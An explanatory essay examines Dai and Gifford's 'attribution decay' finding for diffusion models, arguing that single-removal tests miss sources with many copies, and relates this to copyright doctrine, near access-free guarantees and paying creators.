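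### Switching off parts of a model

Dai and Gifford studied diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained several of these models on different but overlapping parts of the data and averaged their predictions at each step. To remove a training picture from this ensemble, they switched off every model that had trained on it.

Suppose there are four models, A to D, and six pictures, each used to train a different pair of models. If the first picture was used to train A and B, switching them off leaves C and D, which were not trained on it. Each of the other five pictures was used to train C, D or both, so the remaining ensemble was still trained on all of them. Larger ensembles can handle far more pictures. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used 22 models for most of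 its ensembles, which gives 705,432 ways to choose 11.

The researchers then generate the image again with the same prompt and the same starting noise. They do this for every unit of the training data, which can be one picture, all pictures of one person or all works by one artist. The counterfactual radius of an image y is

CR(y) = the largest distance between y and y₋ᵤ over all units u,

where y₋ᵤ is the image generated without unit u. A small radius means that no single removal changes the image much.

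This removal is exact because the remaining models were not trained on the unit, whereas influence functions and unlearning only approximate the absence of data. It also switches off about half of the ensemble, which can change the image for reasons unrelated to the unit. But that should make the radius larger, so it does not explain why some radii were small.

### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, photographs of celebrities, and art. They generated 25 to 100 images with each ensemble and calculated the average radius. It fell roughly as a power law as the training set grew, which they call attribution decay. On logarithmic scales, training set size accounted for 85% of the variation in the average radius when they compared images pixel by pixel, and 59% when they compared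 content. The radius fell even though a larger training set usually has more units to remove, which gives the maximum more chances to be large.

They tested several other explanations. To check that the fall in radius did not come from switching off models, they trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits, one for each possible single-image removal from sets of 256 and 1,024 images, plus one for each full set. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.

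One image is a smaller share of a large training set than of a small one. To keep the share constant, the researchers divided the digit images into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time, about 3 images from a set of 256 and about 85 from a set of 8,192. The radius still fell as the set grew. It also fell when every image received the same number of training passes, and when the models followed text prompts.

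Removing whole artists gave a similar result. In a training set of 1,336 artworks, the picture closest to one generated image was by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing all of Campin's work changed the image substantially. In a set of 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another image was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's work left the image almost unchanged. But the evidence on artists comes from only two ensembles, trained on different art collections, so the size of the training set was not the only difference.

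A radius of exactly zero is unlikely when pixels can take any value. In an experiment with digits whose pixels were all either black or white, 14 of 3,731 generated images had a radius of zero.

### From "not necessary" to "not responsible"

The argument for unattributability has three steps:

1. A unit is responsible for an image only if the image would have been different without it.
2. For some images, removing any one unit makes no noticeable difference.
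3. So no single unit is responsible for those images.

Dai and Gifford have good reasons to test attribution by removing data. An attribution is supposed to identify a cause, and a training picture can resemble an output without having affected it. Removal tests for an effect without relying on resemblance. Dai says in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that if removing data doesn't change the output, the data did not affect it.

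Dai and Gifford's standard is the but-for test, which fails under overdetermination. When duplicate documents are each enough to produce an answer, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so the test identifies none of them as a source. Dai and Gifford cite Lewis's 1973 article on causation in support, but Lewis counts something as a cause if a chain of dependence links it to the outcome, even if the outcome does not depend on it directly.

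An output can have a small radius whether or not it has a main source. One hypothetical training set contains 1,000 reproductions of a painting, and the model draws a near-copy if it has seen at least 100 of them. Removing any one reproduction changes nothing, so the near-copy has a radius of zero, although it plainly comes from that painting. Another training set contains 100,000 unrelated pictures, each of which shifts the output very slightly. The radius is again close to zero, but this output has no main source. Removing all the reproductions together would distinguish the two cases.

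Dai and Gifford tested only single removals. They write that their findings do not rule out attribution to larger groups, and the 2024 version lists the lack of joint removals as a limitation. They suspect that redundancy causes the decay, because the features that matter to a model recur throughout its training data. If so, removing duplicates might make images easier to attribute.

The 2024 version contains one test on large groups. Dai and Gifford removed every training image of one digit or one type of clothing, both by switching off models and by retraining, and the models then generally produced that class less often. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024) defines influence by this kind of group removal.

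### Which controls address copies

The study's controls mostly address other explanations:

| Test | Copies it removes together |
|---|---|
| 1,282 retrained models | None |
| Fixed share of the data removed | Only copies that happen to be in the same random group |
| Same number of training passes | None |
| All pictures of one person removed | Pictures labelled as that person |
| All works by one artist removed | Works credited to that artist, but not imitations by others |
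| Black-and-white digits | Exact duplicates, which the researchers deleted before training |

If two identical pictures are separate units, the ensemble assigns them to different sets of models. Switching off the models trained on one picture always leaves at least one model trained on the other, so some of the copy's influence remains.

The last row of the table shows that exact duplicates cannot explain the 14 images with a radius of zero. But the researchers divided the remaining 59,984 digits into 190 random groups, so near-duplicates of a digit could easily have been in other groups.

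Removing whole artists is the most relevant control for copyright, but it has a similar gap. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests that a model might produce something resembling a Picasso even after all of Picasso's work is removed. If it did, it would most likely have learned from imitations. Dai accepts this possibility in Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026), saying that parodies and other traces of David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* could let a model draw something like it without the original.

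Paul Melcher, who works in image licensing, makes this objection in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*. Melcher argues that removing one file still leaves the work in reproductions, crops and descriptions. Melcher also points out that the largest training set was far smaller than those of commercial generators, which can have around a billion images.

The same problem affects the study's estimate of how often visual similarity misleads. Dai and Gifford attributed each generated image to the most similar training picture, removed the unit containing that picture and generated the image again. If the new image was still closest to the removed picture, they counted the attribution as false, after adjusting for chance. The rate of false attributions rose with the size of the training set, and Melcher concludes that the closest match is almost never the real cause in large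 sets. But if the training data also contained a reproduction of the matching picture, the test would count the attribution as false even if the generated image was a copy of the work, so the rate measures how often the closest match was unnecessary rather than how often it was the wrong source.

### What may carry over to text

Dai and Gifford did not test language models, and MIT describes attribution decay in language models as an open question. The researchers expect decay in other kinds of model because redundancy is a property of the data. Evidence on text supports part of this, since training sets for language models contain many copies and a model can often complete a passage even after every exact match is removed.

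But a small removal effect may mean something different for text than for images. Dai and Gifford note that image generators copy less from larger training sets, which fits their finding that single pictures matter less. In the language models that Meeus and colleagues tested, by contrast, near-duplicates lowered a record's self-influence but made the model reproduce it more closely. A single-removal test could therefore make a paragraph that appears on 10,000 web pages look unattributable, even if the model reproduces it word for word.

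The same could happen with images. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that commercial generators produce near-copies of training pictures at a rate of about one in a million, and present these as attributable exceptions. But if the training data contains many reproductions of a picture, a near-copy of it could also have a very small radius.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) use almost the same term for language models in *Un-Attributability*, but they judge novelty by searching the training data for text with a similar meaning. By that standard, more copies of a source would make it easier to find.

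### What courts ask about copying

Chiba-Okabe (2024) explains in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* that the owner in a US copyright case must show that the defendant copied the work and that the copying was improper. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the work and the similarity between the two works. Striking similarity can be enough by itself. The copying is improper if the works are substantially similar in the elements that copyright protects, which do not include ideas or style.

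Dai and Gifford suggest that if an output is unattributable, this "ostensibly" refutes access. That seems wrong, because access concerns what the actual model trained on, and comparing it with a model that never saw the work does not change its training data. Chiba-Okabe notes that legal writers often treat a work's presence in the training data as sufficient evidence of access.

Causation matters in copyright law. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes a 1970 appeals court opinion that the similarity must result from copying, and a Supreme Court example in which two poets independently write the same poem and neither infringes. A removal test could therefore help distinguish copying from coincidence if it removed every version of the work. If the model still produced a similar image, coincidence would be more plausible. Removing one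 version cannot show this, because the model may have copied another.

The law also gives little weight to whether another copy was available. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) argue in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that defendants cannot excuse copying from the plaintiff by showing that they would otherwise have copied from another source. They compare AI generation to subconscious copying. A court held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying the song "He's So Fine", even though his mind was no easier to inspect than a model's parameters.

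An unattributable output also does not settle whether the training was lawful, as Yavuz points out. According to Melcher, two federal judges disagreed in June 2025 about whether a flood of competing AI works counts against fair use, the US exception that permits some unlicensed copying. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup rejected the argument that it does. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria wrote that this market harm would often decide the question, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not made that case. Plaintiffs can argue market harm without tracing a particular output.

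### Comparing a model with one that never saw the work

Vyas and colleagues proposed a way to certify a model before anyone disputes its outputs. For every copyrighted work C, they compare the model with a "safe" model trained without access to C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, output y and work C,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x),

where p and safe_C are the probabilities that the two models give the output. If the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing something substantially similar to C, and k is 3, the certified model's chance is at most eight in a billion.

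Training a safe model for every work would take too much computation, so they split the data into halves and train one model on each. If each work appears only once, one of the two models never saw it. They then give every output the smaller of its two probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose work C₁ is in the first half, C₂ is in the second, and each model recites the work it saw half of the time:

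| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller value | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combined model never recites either work. But if C₁ is in both halves and C₂ is in neither, both models may recite C₁ half the time, and so will the combined model. The two models agree perfectly, so the calculation gives k = 0, the best possible score, even though neither model is safe for C₁.

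Vyas and colleagues state this assumption. They recommend removing duplicates or grouping works by content or author, and they extend the method to works that appear up to m times. A developer would then need to split the data into at least m + 1 parts to be sure that one part lacks the work, which is impractical for a passage with thousands of copies.

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) that such guarantees are too strict because they restrict a model's use of facts, ideas and fair quotations, which the law allows. They also argue that the guarantees are too lenient because they can miss copying of a work the model never saw, if another work it did see contained the same protected expression.

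*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can recite a work even without duplicates. Suppose a prompt describes the ideas in a work. The model that saw the work recites it with certainty, and the model that did not see it gives that text a probability of one in a billion. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each text, which is one in a billion for the work and zero for everything else. After rescaling, it always recites the work. The definition allows this because k can vary between prompts, and here it is about 30. Cohen also shows that even with a small, fixed k, a user could reconstruct the whole training set from many answers. Cohen designed these models to show that such failures are possible, so the proofs do not establish how often ordinary models would fail.

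Chiba-Okabe separates the chance that a model will infringe in future from whether a particular output infringes. Near access-freeness can help with the first. For the second, the judge or jury can compare the two works directly, so it matters little that similar outputs are rare. The near access-freeness guarantee mainly weakens similarity as evidence of access. If other evidence makes access 50% likely, and the guarantee limits the ratio of probabilities to about 1.1, even a striking similarity can raise that probability only to about 52.5%. If the training records already prove access, the guarantee makes no difference. A developer would therefore benefit most from the guarantee by keeping those records secret, which Chiba-Okabe considers ethically questionable.

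### Credit and payment

If payment depends on single removals, creators whose work went into the model earn nothing from an unattributable image. Collecting more data would then tend to reduce what a company owes for each image. Dai makes a similar point about copyright in the interview with Yavuz: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that creators already have little control over how their work is used and gain little from it. Paying by single removals would probably not change that.

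Creators still have a claim as a group. Dai notes that without any artwork, the model would not exist. Shapley values offer a way to divide a collective payment, which single removals do not. *Efficient Shapley Values for Attributing Global Properties of Diffusion Models* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies them to groups of training images. The group scores of Murata and colleagues would need further work before they could serve as shares, because they do not necessarily add up to the effect of removing several groups together. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues consider current attribution methods too unreliable for practical use in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (2026). Melcher recommends that, before training begins, developers record which works they licensed or took, which would at least establish who belongs to the group.

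Dai and Gifford also describe how a company can produce images that are certain to be unattributable, by generating images until one has a small enough radius. Gifford told MIT that companies need to adopt such advances to show that their outputs do not derive from individual people or works. But this filter would favour works with many copies. It could reject an image that drew on one obscure photograph and accept a near-copy of a famous painting, because other reproductions of the painting would keep the near-copy's radius small.

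Cohen proposes that the company pay for an infringing output if the copied work appeared too often in its training data, which experts could check by examining the data. Under that rule, 1,000 reproductions of a painting would make the company responsible for a near-copy, while a single-removal test would identify no source for it.
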